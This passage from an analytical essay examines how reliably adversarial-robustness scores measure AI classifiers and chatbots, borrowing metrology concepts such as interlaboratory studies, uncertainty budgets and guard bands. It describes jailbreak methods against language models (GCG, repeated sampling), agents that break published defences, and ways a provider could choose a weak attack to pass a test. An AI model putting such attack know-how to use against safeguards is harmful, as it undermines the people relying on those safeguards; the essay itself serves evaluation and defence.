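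A fixed attack therefore looks defensible for deterministic image classifiers with well-studied adversarial training, at the distance they were trained for. For an unfamiliar defence, past results give a laboratory no good reason to trust the same attack. An expert who can read the design has to decide which case a product belongs to.

### Language models

The evidence for stable scores comes from a narrow problem with a clear definition of failure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks has since moved to language models, where problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their paper appeared at a leading conference in 2026, and its title includes the claim that the field "is not making any progress".

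A laboratory can test a classifier by comparing its labels with the correct ones. A chatbot produces free text, and people can disagree over whether an answer is harmful. Many researchers use another language model to judge the answers, but that model also makes mistakes and may be open to attack. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score because both models miss the same harmful answers.

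Language models also have no natural counterpart to ε. Researchers limit pixel changes so that the altered picture still shows a cat, but a harmful answer is unwelcome whatever the user typed, so they usually allow any input. Gradients are also much less useful for text because it comes in separate words. Automated attacks have long been better than people at finding the worst case for image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still found better attacks on language models than automated methods did. A fixed program would therefore be a weak test of a language model from the start.

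Later testers have defeated several language-model safeguards whose original evaluations had overestimated their strength.

Developers also patch closed models without announcing it. If an attack succeeds less often a month later, the defence may have improved in general, or the company may only have blocked that attack. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but they doubt that worst-case performance, which robust accuracy measures, has improved much.

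Some researchers are more optimistic, because preventing a model from ever giving certain answers may be easier than labelling every picture correctly, and because limits on pixel changes were always a simplified stand-in for real attacks. Both points have some force, but they concern which problem deserves the effort, and neither provides a score that would hold up under a stronger attack. Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrower problems with formal definitions, as researchers did with ε. A standard for high-risk chatbots could do the same, for example by testing whether an attacker can make the system send an email it should not send, which a laboratory can check directly.

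### Automated attackers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If that were still true, testing each new defence would require scarce experts, and regular re-testing would be expensive.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim by having language-model agents try to break published defences without human help. The paper's agent broke 75% of the defences that resembled homework exercises, but only 13% of those with real research code. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Carlini and Tramèr, who worked on both this paper and the 2020 one, were well placed to judge what the task involves.

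These figures are from March 2025, and current coding agents could probably do a good deal better. Even at 21%, an agent was worth running, because it takes little effort to try and a successful attack is easy to confirm.

Agents make it realistic for a laboratory to design a new attack for each product, which would fill the largest gap in a fixed test, but they also let anyone else do the same once the product is on sale. Scores for unfamiliar defences may therefore fall sooner than they used to, when a defence could survive for a year or two only because no expert had examined it. The effect on adversarially trained classifiers is harder to predict. Years of human work on stronger attacks have lowered their scores by only fractions of a point, so either there is little left to find or people have been looking in the wrong places.

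### Registered predictions and repeat attacks

More papers like the existing ones won't settle whether robustness results survive stronger attacks, because researchers choose which models to attack and seldom publish attacks that fail. A better study would have laboratories state in advance how far they expect a robustness score to fall under a stronger attack.

When a laboratory tested a product, it would register a prediction, such as "with 90% confidence, accuracy at this budget will still be at least 64% in two years", and deposit the exact model and test images with a neutral body. Two years later, a team not involved in the original test would attack the same model, using any method published in the meantime, within a fixed limit on staff time and computing. The organisers would draw the models at random from those that had passed a conformity test and publish every result, including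 attacks that did not lower accuracy any further.

Fifty products would be enough for a useful check of the laboratories' 90% predictions. If the predictions were sound, about 45 should hold. Ten or more failures would then occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time, assuming the products' results were independent, so that many would be good evidence of overconfidence.

The organisers should sample adversarially trained classifiers, products with newer defences and language-model systems separately, because a good average could hide very poor results in one group. If the predictions held for the adversarially trained classifiers, a standard could prescribe a fixed attack for them and add a small allowance for future attacks. Failure on these classifiers would seriously weaken the case for a fixed test, because they are the group for which it is most likely to work.

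## Would two laboratories get the same result?

If two laboratories attacking the same model today reported different scores, neither predictions about future attacks nor a pass mark would mean much. A provider whose classifier scored 65% at one laboratory and 58% at another would reasonably ask which had tested it properly.

Two laboratories testing an image classifier would probably get results within a fraction of a percentage point of each other if they ran the same version of the same program on the same images. If they agreed only on the name of the attack, their results could differ widely.

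### How an interlaboratory study works

Metrologists answer this question by experiment. An organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories, and each laboratory measures its sample several times using the same written method. The spread within each laboratory gives the repeatability. Adding the spread between laboratories gives the reproducibility. The basic design is in Part 2 of ISO 5725, which ISO reissued in December 2025. With s_r for the standard deviation within a laboratory, s_L for the one between laboratories and s_R for reproducibility:

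s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

In a hypothetical study, three laboratories each attack the same classifier twice, with different random seeds. The first reports attacked accuracies of 65.0% and 65.2%, the second 64.8% and 65.0%, and the third 69.9% and 70.1%. Each laboratory's two results differ by 0.2 points, so the repeatability standard deviation, s_r, is about 0.14 points. But the third laboratory's accuracies are about 5 points higher than the others, which raises the reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, to about 2.9 points.

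The American standards body ASTM defines a repeatability limit. Two results from the same laboratory should differ by less than this limit about 95% of the time. It is roughly 2.8 times s_r, or 0.4 points here. The same calculation with s_R gives 8.1 points for results from different laboratories. None of the three laboratories could have discovered this larger variation by repeating its own test. (A real study would need more than three.) *Proficiency Testing*, from the Dutch metrology institute VSL, makes a similar point about systematic deviations that develop over time, and notes that ISO/IEC 17025 therefore requires laboratories to take part in outside comparisons.

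Saint-Gobain Isover organised such a study in 2002, in which laboratories used X-rays to measure the composition of a borosilicate glass. *XRF Round-robin test St. Gobain*, a page by CRB, one of the participants, gives an overall sodium oxide content of 16.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.165 percentage points between laboratories. Two laboratories would therefore normally have agreed to within about 0.46 points. CRB's own result, 16.80%, was very close to the overall figure. But CRB reported 1.20% for aluminium oxide, more than four standard deviations below the overall figure of 1.49% (standard deviation 0.07). It would have struggled to notice this discrepancy on its own. The page doesn't give repeatability, so it is unclear how much of the spread came from variation within each laboratory.

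No comparable study of adversarial robustness seems to have been published. Using ISO's basic design would also be premature, because ISO intends it for methods that are already standardised and regularly used in several laboratories.

### The same attack from different libraries

The nearest evidence comes from a comparison of software. Researchers usually download PGD from a library of ready-made attacks, and several libraries offer their own version. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original developers' code, on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers. Each attack kept its default settings, apart from a few adjustments to fit a common limit of 2,000 calculations per image, counting each classification and each gradient separately.

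They scored the attacks by plotting accuracy under attack against the perturbation budget. A strong attack makes this curve drop quickly, leaving a small area under it. For comparison, they built a best possible curve from the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found for each image. The score, which they call optimality, is

(area if the attack finds nothing − area under its curve) / (area if the attack finds nothing − area under the best curve)

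If these areas were 10 for no success, 4 for the attack and 2 for the best curve, the optimality would be (10 − 4)/(10 − 2), or 75%. Because optimality covers all budgets, a gap in optimality can't be converted into a gap in accuracy at the single budget of 4/255.

The table shows PGD from five libraries on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Library | Optimality under ℓ2 | Optimality under ℓ∞ |
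|---|---|---|
| TorchAttacks | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| ART | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Foolbox | 86.4% | 94.6% |
| DeepRobust | 67.6% | 97.9% |
| AdvLib | 29.4% | 95.9% |

All five libraries call their attack PGD. Under ℓ∞, the distance in the provider's declaration, their results are within 3.3 percentage points of each other, but under ℓ2 they are up to 65.5 points apart. The ℓ∞ results also varied more on an undefended classifier, from 77.4% to 96.9%.

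Some of the differences come from a single default setting. Auto-PGD under ℓ1 had an optimality of 90.9% in its developers' version and about 26% in ART's, which starts the attack from five random points instead of one. More starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the permitted calculations before the attack reached smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, AdvLib's Auto-PGD reached 97%, while the original reached 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues observed that these two versions maximise different measures of error by default.

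The number of images processed at once can also change the result. With CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, the TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD classified each image once and stopped without calculating any gradients, but it was among the best attacks under ℓ∞ when it processed one image at a time.

One team ran all of *AttackBench*'s experiments on one computing cluster, so it is not an interlaboratory study. It probably exaggerates how much competent laboratories would disagree, because they would notice an attack that finished instantly. A provider testing its own product has less reason to look closely, and could use ART's defaults and still comply with a rule that only prescribes Auto-PGD. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods also leaves such choices open. To settle them, a standard would have to name the program and its version and fix every setting, including the batch size.

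*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a follow-up, describes a continuously updated leaderboard of attack implementations. A standards committee could use it to choose an implementation, but would then have to keep that choice for the life of the standard.

### Steps, seeds and rounding

Even if two laboratories use the same program, different settings can give them different results. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the original test of a defence that combines several networks. The defence kept 48% accuracy against PGD with 10 steps, but 0% with 100 steps.

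The result also depends on which image the attack returns. PGD may find an adversarial example at step 40 and lose it by step 100. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD versions in four widely used libraries returned the last image, whether or not it fooled the model. For one defence, this discarded a successful attack on 23% of the images.

Random seeds should have less effect on an ordinary classifier. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 test images are borderline, so the attack breaks each of them in about half of its runs. The number broken then varies with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.2 images, which is about 0.2 points. If each laboratory drew its own 1,000 images, the sampling would add a standard deviation of about 1.5 points at an accuracy of 65%. A study of the attack method would therefore have to use the same images in every laboratory, even if the legal test uses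 fresh ones.

Number formats can cause much larger errors. Training with a defence called distillation makes the gradient useless, just as multiplying the scores did in the earlier example. When Pintor and colleagues calculated the gradient from the raw scores instead of the probabilities, accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1%.

Hardware could have a subtler effect. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a rounding difference between two graphics processors can turn a tiny positive value into a negative one. The attack then moves that pixel the other way, and after 100 steps the two machines may have quite different pictures. Usually both pictures will fool the model or neither will, so the effect on the score is probably small. Cinà and colleagues expect their optimality scores to carry over between machines, but not their running times. However, they used only one type of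 processor.

Laboratories can settle many such disagreements by exchanging the altered pictures, since each can check the other's successes without repeating the search. When an organiser combines the results, it makes more sense to count an image as broken if any laboratory broke it than to average the laboratories' figures. In a glass comparison, the average is a sensible estimate of the true composition. But errors in attacked accuracy are all overestimates as long as the pictures stay within the budget, so an average would give weight to attacks that failed. If one laboratory breaks 270 images and another breaks 240, including 10 that the first missed, the combined count is 280, and the classifier in the earlier example has an attacked accuracy of 64%.

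### Counting attempts on language models

Two laboratories testing a chatbot may both report an "attack success rate" and mean different things by it. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), such rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities accurately.

Their main example fails the first condition. A published study compared two ways of making the language model Llama 2 answer harmful requests. GCG adds a string of characters to the request and improves that string over 500 steps. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The study reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. But it took only one answer per request for GCG, while for Generation Exploitation it took eight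 answers at each of 49 settings and counted a success if the best of those 392 answers succeeded.

Many attempts make almost any attack look good. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 392, this is about 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests from another study to a version of Llama 2 without an attack, repeating each one 50 times at a setting that makes the answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. With a single attempt per request, the other study had reported 31%, and its best attack had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but the elaborate attack may have added little beyond what repeating the requests achieves.

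The average success rate of single attempts doesn't determine the result of repeated ones either. Suppose one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, for an average of 20%. After 49 attempts at each, the first will almost certainly have succeeded at least once, but the second won't have. If each succeeds 20% of the time, the average is the same, but both will almost certainly have succeeded at least once after 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that making the settings more random mostly left the single-attempt rate at about 20% but raised the rate for the best of 49.

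A legal test would have to fix the number of attempts, ideally at the number a real attacker could make before the provider blocked the account. Laboratories could also report the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which would make their results easier to compare.

The requests need as much care. The same collection of 160 supposedly forbidden requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any provider's rules would forbid. A chatbot that helpfully answered all ten of the collection's requests about political activities would appear very unsafe, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of those answers would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They judged that two clearly would not and that seven were borderline.

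### Errors by automated judges

The programs that judge a chatbot's answers also make mistakes, and these can distort a comparison. If α is the true share of harmful answers, the expected success rate is

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it flags by mistake) × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the attack success rates measured this way are expected to be 46% and 60%.

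This happens because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. Suppose it reads 100 answers from each, 50 of them harmful. For the first system, it flags 38 harmful answers and 8 harmless ones, for a total of 46. For the second, it flags 45 harmful answers and 15 harmless ones, for a total of 60. It makes 20 mistakes on each system, counting the harmful answers it misses. Someone therefore has to check the judge's errors separately for each system and each kind of attack, because using the same judge everywhere and knowing its overall accuracy are not enough.

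Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a judge based on fixed rules gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) tested this by giving the same answers to eight evaluators. The choice of evaluator and of the cutoff for "harmful" changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model appeared more robust. The experiment covered only two models, two attacks and English requests from one data set. But the paper also reviewed 76 studies and found that researchers often take their criteria from earlier data sets or judges instead of stating them. Two laboratories could easily adopt different criteria without noticing.

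*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes Chouldechova and colleagues' diagnosis as qualitative and examines which gaps in the evidence more data would close. More requests would reduce sampling error, but not any bias in the judge.

Statisticians at NIST have begun work on a related problem. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that evaluators may not make clear which they are estimating. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and used a statistical model to split the variation in results by source, much as ISO 5725 separates variation within laboratories from variation between them. An organiser could extend this approach to attacks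 by having several laboratories score the same chatbots with several judges and estimating how much each contributes to the variation in scores.

Consistent practices for reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026.

### Planting an adversarial example

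Chemists often check a method by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and seeing whether the method finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do something similar with attacks. For each test image, they

1. create random variations of the image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit
2. keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart
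3. check that it does so perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't
4. run the original attack on the modified network.

The modified network gives the original image one label and the variations at the limit another, so each of those variations is an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that finds none has failed on a problem with a known solution. To pass, an attack must succeed on at least 95% of the images, and it should do clearly better than random guessing given about the same number of tries.

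Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, but not the remaining two. The original attack on one of these two found the planted examples for only 4% of the images, and its code contained an error that changed the model's behaviour during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. Their new attack on the other defence reduced its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

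The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had set it to avoid the model's predicted label rather than the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, the test was too easy because random guessing found a planted example more than 75% of the time.

The test may also be too strict, or may be detecting weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Better attacks eventually broke all thirteen defences, but four of those attacks still failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks exist in those four cases.

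A tester can make the test easier by planting more adversarial examples, or harder by leaving less room around them. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack with random guessing. That is reasonable for researchers checking their own work for errors. In a conformity test, the authority should set the difficulty beforehand. Otherwise, a provider could make the test easier until a mediocre attack passed.

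### Signs that an attack has failed

A laboratory can also look for trouble while the attack runs. Pintor and colleagues list six signs:

- The gradient is zero, or the program can't calculate it.
- The model's error changes sharply when the picture changes by a tiny random amount.
- The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different picture.
- The attack is still making progress when it stops.
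- The attack fools the substitute model used to calculate gradients, but not the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the change.

The last sign is telling because an attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier checklist, includes a similar check, that accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing when the permitted change is large.

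Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven defences and found at least one sign in the original evaluation of each. They found none in two evaluations that they considered sound. They had chosen the seven defences partly because earlier work had shown that the evaluations were wrong, so this is fairly weak evidence of how well the signs work on an unfamiliar product. When they attacked six other models with Auto-PGD, the last sign appeared for all six, and they called those evaluations unreliable. But five of the six were in RobustBench, where the scores of adversarially trained models have barely fallen since. The last sign is probably better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof that a score is wrong.

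*Auto-ART* builds this kind of screening into an automated tool. The tool checks for gradient masking before the main test, partly by comparing white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15 for the difference. Two laboratories using such a tool would need the same thresholds, or one might investigate a product that the other passed.

### Models as reference materials

Laboratories that analyse glass can buy a piece whose composition is already known and check their equipment against it. The German materials institute BAM certified one such glass, BAM-S006, by having experienced laboratories measure 13 trace elements and nine main components.

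A shared model could serve the same purpose, and in some ways it would be better than glass, because every laboratory can have an identical copy that never wears out. RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, already offers a large collection of models that users can load with two lines of code.

The difficulty is establishing the reference value. Agreement between laboratories can provide it for glass, but laboratories attacking a classifier could all miss the same adversarial examples, so the value would have to come from another source.

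For a network that a verifier can handle, proofs can put bounds on robust accuracy. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks in the verification competition, it lies between 35.49% and 36.83% at a perturbation size of 8/255. If a laboratory reported 45% on the same images, its attack would have missed adversarial examples for at least 8% of them. A result below 35.49% would also point to a mistake. Networks like this are useful for catching gross errors, but they may be easy to attack, so a good result on them is weak evidence of how well a laboratory would test an unfamiliar defence.

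A harder check would be to have laboratories test defences that researchers have already broken. Pintor and colleagues reduced one defence's accuracy under attack from 67% to 9%, so a laboratory that still reported 67% would not be ready to test similar products. Networks with planted adversarial examples could extend the check to other designs.

Public reference models would soon become much less useful, because laboratories could tune their attacks to them. Croce and colleagues recommend comparing attacks on many models for a similar reason. An organiser could instead send each laboratory ten undisclosed models, some with proven bounds, some with known but well-hidden weaknesses and some with ordinary adversarial training. The laboratories would return their scores with the altered pictures, so the organiser could check every claimed failure. The organiser would need ten new models for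 the next round.

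## How uncertain is a robustness score, and who bears the doubt?

Even if every laboratory reported the same score, an authority would still need to know how far that score might be from the product's robust accuracy. Metrologists estimate this with an uncertainty budget, which lists the possible sources of error and the size of each. How to handle the remaining doubt is partly a legal question, because someone must bear the risk of a wrong decision when the test can't settle whether the product passes.

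### A budget for one score

Suppose a standard requires a robust accuracy of at least 50% at 4/255. A laboratory draws 1,000 fresh images and attacks a classifier on all of them. The classifier still labels 560 correctly, so its attacked accuracy is 56%.

Another 1,000 images would have given a slightly different count. The usual formula for a proportion gives the standard uncertainty from this sampling:

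u = √(0.56 × 0.44 / 1000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points

The attack's random starting points add very little uncertainty. With the 20 borderline images from the earlier example, they contribute about 0.2 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total stays at 1.6 points.

To keep the risk of wrongly accepting a product at about 5%, the laboratory can require a margin of 1.645 standard uncertainties, or 2.6 points, which metrologists call a guard band. This raises the acceptance limit from 50% to 52.6%, and the product passes by 3.4 points.

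But the budget leaves out the most important item, the adversarial examples that the attack may have missed.

| Source of error | Size | Effect on the score | With 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test images | 1.6 points | too high or too low | 0.16 points |
| Random starting points | 0.2 points | too high or too low | 0.02 points |
| Adversarial examples that the attack missed | unknown | too high | unknown |

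With 100,000 images, the laboratory would know very precisely what this attack achieves and nothing more about what a better one would achieve.

A verifier can put a lower bound on robust accuracy. If it proves 350 of the 1,000 images safe, the certified accuracy is 35%, about what one verifier achieved on a small network at 8/255. The classifier's robust accuracy on these images is then between 35% and 56%. The required 50% falls inside that range, so the results don't show whether the classifier meets the requirement. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range only slightly, to between 32.5% and 58.6%.

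The verdict depends on the 210 images that survived the attack but have not been proved robust. If more than 34 of them have an undiscovered adversarial example, the product no longer meets the 52.6% limit. If more than 60 do, its robust accuracy on the sample is below 50%. A total of 34 would be surprisingly high for a classifier with ordinary adversarial training, tested with AutoAttack at the distance it was trained for, but not for an unfamiliar defence. When ordinary adversarially trained classifiers have been tested this way, newer attacks have typically broken only a few more images per thousand.

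### Why the laboratory can't correct the error

Metrologists normally correct a systematic error if they can work out its size, as with the steel rod measured at the wrong temperature. In the GUM, JCGM (2008) recommends including the correction's uncertainty in the budget. An unrecognised effect can't appear in the budget, but it still makes the result wrong.

A weak attack falls between these cases because we know the direction of the error but not its size. The nearest parallel in the GUM comes from chemistry. A chemist who adds a reagent until a signal appears always adds slightly too much. JCGM advises assuming a probability distribution for the excess. If every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely, the chemist subtracts half the maximum from the amount added.

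The laboratory could do the same by treating every shortfall in the attack between 0 and 21 points as equally likely. It would subtract the midpoint, 10.5 points, from the measured 56% to get a corrected score of 45.5%, with a standard uncertainty of 21/√12, or 6.1 points. The chance that robust accuracy on these images is at least 50% would be 6/21, or 29%.

The calculation follows the rules, but its result is of very little use. The chemist's maximum comes from the apparatus, for instance from the size of the last drop, whereas the laboratory's depends on the verifier. A worse verifier that proved only 100 images safe would lower the corrected score to 33% and the chance of conformity to 13%, although the classifier hadn't changed. The calculation also treats all shortfalls as equally likely, but past results suggest that the shortfall is near zero for ordinary adversarial training and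 very large for many other defences.

Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, advises correcting an error only if the corrected result is less uncertain than the uncorrected one. The calculation above nominally meets that condition, but only because the 6.1 points come from the same assumption. JCGM recommends getting more data when an uncertainty estimated in this way matters a lot. Here that would mean using a stronger attack or a better verifier.

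Another option is to leave the score alone and widen the uncertainty on one side. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, worked out how to do this for factories. Their examples include a manufacturer whose position indicators all read about 0.5% too high. Adjusting each one would cost more than it was worth, because customers accept errors of up to 1%. With y for the reading, U for the ordinary uncertainty and δ for the known error, the true value lies between

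y − (U + δ) and y + (U − δ)

If U − δ is negative, they replace it with zero. They warn against treating δ as another random error and adding its square to U², because when δ is twice the standard uncertainty, an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time would then do so less than 80% of the time.

The asymmetric interval suits robustness scores measured by attacks. If a standards committee allows 1 point for undiscovered adversarial examples, the lower end is 56 − 2.6 − 1 = 52.4%, and the product passes. If it allows 4 points, the lower end is 49.4%, and the product fails.

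However, the method needs an estimate of δ, which could only come from experience with similar products. The committee could make a defensible guess now for adversarially trained image classifiers and improve it with the registered predictions described earlier. A new kind of defence might need an allowance so large that no product would pass without a proof.

### Three decision rules

A decision rule determines who bears the remaining doubt. The JCGM guide that OIML reissued describes three main options, including simple acceptance and guarded acceptance. Under simple acceptance, also called "shared risk", a product passes if its reading is inside the legal limit, and producers and users both bear the consequences of wrong decisions. Guarded acceptance protects users by setting the acceptance limit inside the legal limit, as in the example above.

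Guarded rejection moves the acceptance limit beyond the permitted range, so that an authority acts only on clear evidence. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police issue a ticket only when the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

The table shows how often a classifier would pass each kind of test with 1,000 images and a required accuracy of 50%. It does not yet account for undiscovered adversarial examples.

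| Long-run accuracy under the attack | Simple acceptance (limit 50%) | Guarded acceptance (limit 52.6%) | Guarded rejection (limit 47.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 11% | 0.2% | 66% |
| 50% | 51% | 5% | 95% |
| 52% | 90% | 36% | 99.8% |

Guarded acceptance would reject a good product with 52% accuracy about two times in three, and guarded rejection would let through a bad product with 48% accuracy about as often. In a guide for legal metrology, OIML (2017) stresses that a single test cannot favour both sides. A larger sample would help both sides but would cost more.

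ILAC, the worldwide association of laboratory accreditation bodies, recommends in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) that the parties agree on the rule before the test, because the same reading can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wide one. One rule in the guide sets the guard band at 0.83 times the expanded uncertainty, which is normally two standard uncertainties. That keeps the risk of accepting a bad product below 5% and gives the same 2.6 points as above.

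A laboratory may also use more than two verdicts. In one of ILAC's examples, a reading just inside the limit is a "conditional pass" and one just outside it is a "conditional fail". This is more honest than reporting a bare pass, but a regulator still has to decide whether a shop may sell a product with a conditional fail. The standard *Statistical methods*, a guideline for checking conformity, allows for inconclusive results but gives no rules for acting on them.

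### How a guard band can reward a weak attack

These rules all assume that the laboratory has already dealt with known systematic errors. In another of the JCGM guide's examples, a laboratory tests animals for the banned steroid nandrolone, with a threshold of 2.00 µg per litre. It first adds a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples and finds no significant systematic error in its method. It then calculates a guard band of 0.37 µg per litre. A laboratory that puts a 2.6-point guard band on an attacked accuracy has not checked its method for systematic error in this way.

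A guard band that covers only sampling uncertainty does not reduce the provider's incentive to prefer an unskilled attacker, because a weak attack raises the score without widening the band. By contrast, an imprecise laboratory normally needs a wide guard band, so a manufacturer with a good product prefers a precise laboratory.

One remedy is to pass a product only if its certified accuracy meets the limit. Another is to set the allowance for undiscovered adversarial examples centrally. ILAC describes a similar arrangement in anti-doping, where all laboratories use the same guard band regardless of their own uncertainty. A robustness standard could prescribe one allowance for each combination of product type and attack program, with larger allowances for weaker programs.

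A failing result needs no such allowance. If only 460 of the 1,000 images survive, sampling could explain a true figure of up to about 48.6%, which is still below 50%. Any adversarial examples that the attack missed would make the product worse. For this test, the possible verdicts are therefore:

- certified accuracy of at least 52.6%: the product conforms
- attacked accuracy below 47.4%: it doesn't conform
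- anything else: undecided.

If the law makes the provider prove conformity, most large networks will fail for lack of proof. Making the authority prove non-conformity instead will leave many fragile products on sale until somebody finds an attack that works against them.

### Scales and meters

Legal metrology mostly avoids this dilemma by keeping the uncertainty small. Legislators set a maximum permissible error, which limits how far an instrument's reading may be from the value of a known standard. The inspector's standard must be much more accurate than that. OIML gives one third or one fifth of the permissible error as typical limits on the test's uncertainty. For a grocery scale with a permissible error of 0.5 g, one third is about 0.17 g. Simple acceptance then works well, because only scales very close to the limit can get the wrong verdict.

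OIML also advises rule-makers to consider the lowest uncertainty a test can physically attain when they set the limit on error. If that uncertainty is still too high, they may have to permit a larger error.

The inspector can trust the weight because someone has compared it with a more accurate one, which was itself compared with a still more accurate one, and so on in an unbroken chain. Metrologists call this traceability. Each comparison adds a known amount of uncertainty.

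Sampling would fit into this system fairly easily. If a standard tolerated an error of 3 points in a declared score, the one-third rule would allow an expanded uncertainty of 1 point. The laboratory would need about 10,000 images, which is expensive but feasible. The attack has no comparable calibration chain. A laboratory can check it against progressively stronger attacks, but these comparisons end at the strongest attack anyone has tried, and only a proof could provide a fixed reference.

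Metrologists have something like a reference weight for conventional software. *Metrological AI Reliability Verification* (Zeuner and Couvreur, 2025) mentions TraCIM, a service through which Germany's PTB supplies test data for checking programs that evaluate measurements. This works because PTB can independently establish the right answer to a calculation, but nobody knows the true robust accuracy of a large classifier.

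Zeuner and Couvreur of METAS, Switzerland's metrology institute, knew of no public initiative to qualify AI applications for measuring systems. They are developing a test scheme in which the client brings its own list of requirements, so testing could start without waiting for a standard. Manufacturers may also specify how they interpret the properties under test, so they could choose an interpretation that ignores undiscovered attacks.

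Metrologists could face this question in practice. Thiel sees a possible overlap between the AI Act and measuring law in electricity, gas, water and heat meters that are part of critical infrastructure, although few instruments use AI so far.

Measurement law also allows for ageing. In the EU, a shop scale in use may have twice the error permitted when it was new. Authorities accept that some instruments on the market will be wrong. WELMEC, the European cooperation of legal metrology authorities, describes setting an acceptable rate of non-conforming instruments based on the risks.

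Setting an acceptable rate of non-conforming products makes sense for scales because they wear out separately. If 2% of them are wrong, 98% of customers still get an accurate weight. Copies of a classifier have the same weaknesses, so when somebody publishes a better attack, the non-conforming share can jump from 0% to 100%.

### Diesel cars and the conformity factor

EU emissions law shows what can happen when the test is less certain and the industry is under pressure. The Euro 6 rules limit nitrogen oxides from diesel cars to 80 mg per kilometre. Inspectors originally checked this only in a laboratory, with the car on rollers. On real roads, many diesel cars emitted several times the limit, some because their software detected the test.

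The European Commission therefore added a road test, in which the car carries a portable analyser. Portable analysers are less accurate than laboratory ones, and in 2016 the Commission allowed for this by multiplying the limit by a "conformity factor":

permitted emissions on the road = 80 mg/km × conformity factor

The permanent factor was to be 1.5, with the extra 0.5 representing the additional uncertainty of the portable equipment. Until then, a temporary factor of 2.1 applied, starting with new models in September 2017. The temporary factor was set higher partly to account for measurement uncertainty and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt.

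Paris, Brussels and Madrid asked the EU's General Court to annul the factors. The cities, which wanted to restrict dirty cars to reduce air pollution, argued that the Commission had in effect raised a limit that only the European Parliament and the Council could change. In December 2018 the court agreed. It accepted that technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but found this gap so large that the road test could not show whether a car met the Euro 6 limit. It annulled the factors but kept them in force for a transitional period so that cars already approved would keep their legal basis.

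Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside because the cities had no right to bring the case. In its view, the regulation did not prevent them from restricting traffic and so did not affect them directly. The Court never decided whether the Commission had the power to set the factors.

Meanwhile the Commission lowered the permanent factor twice.

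| Year adopted | Conformity factor | Permitted on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (temporary) | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| 2016 (permanent) | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| 2018 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

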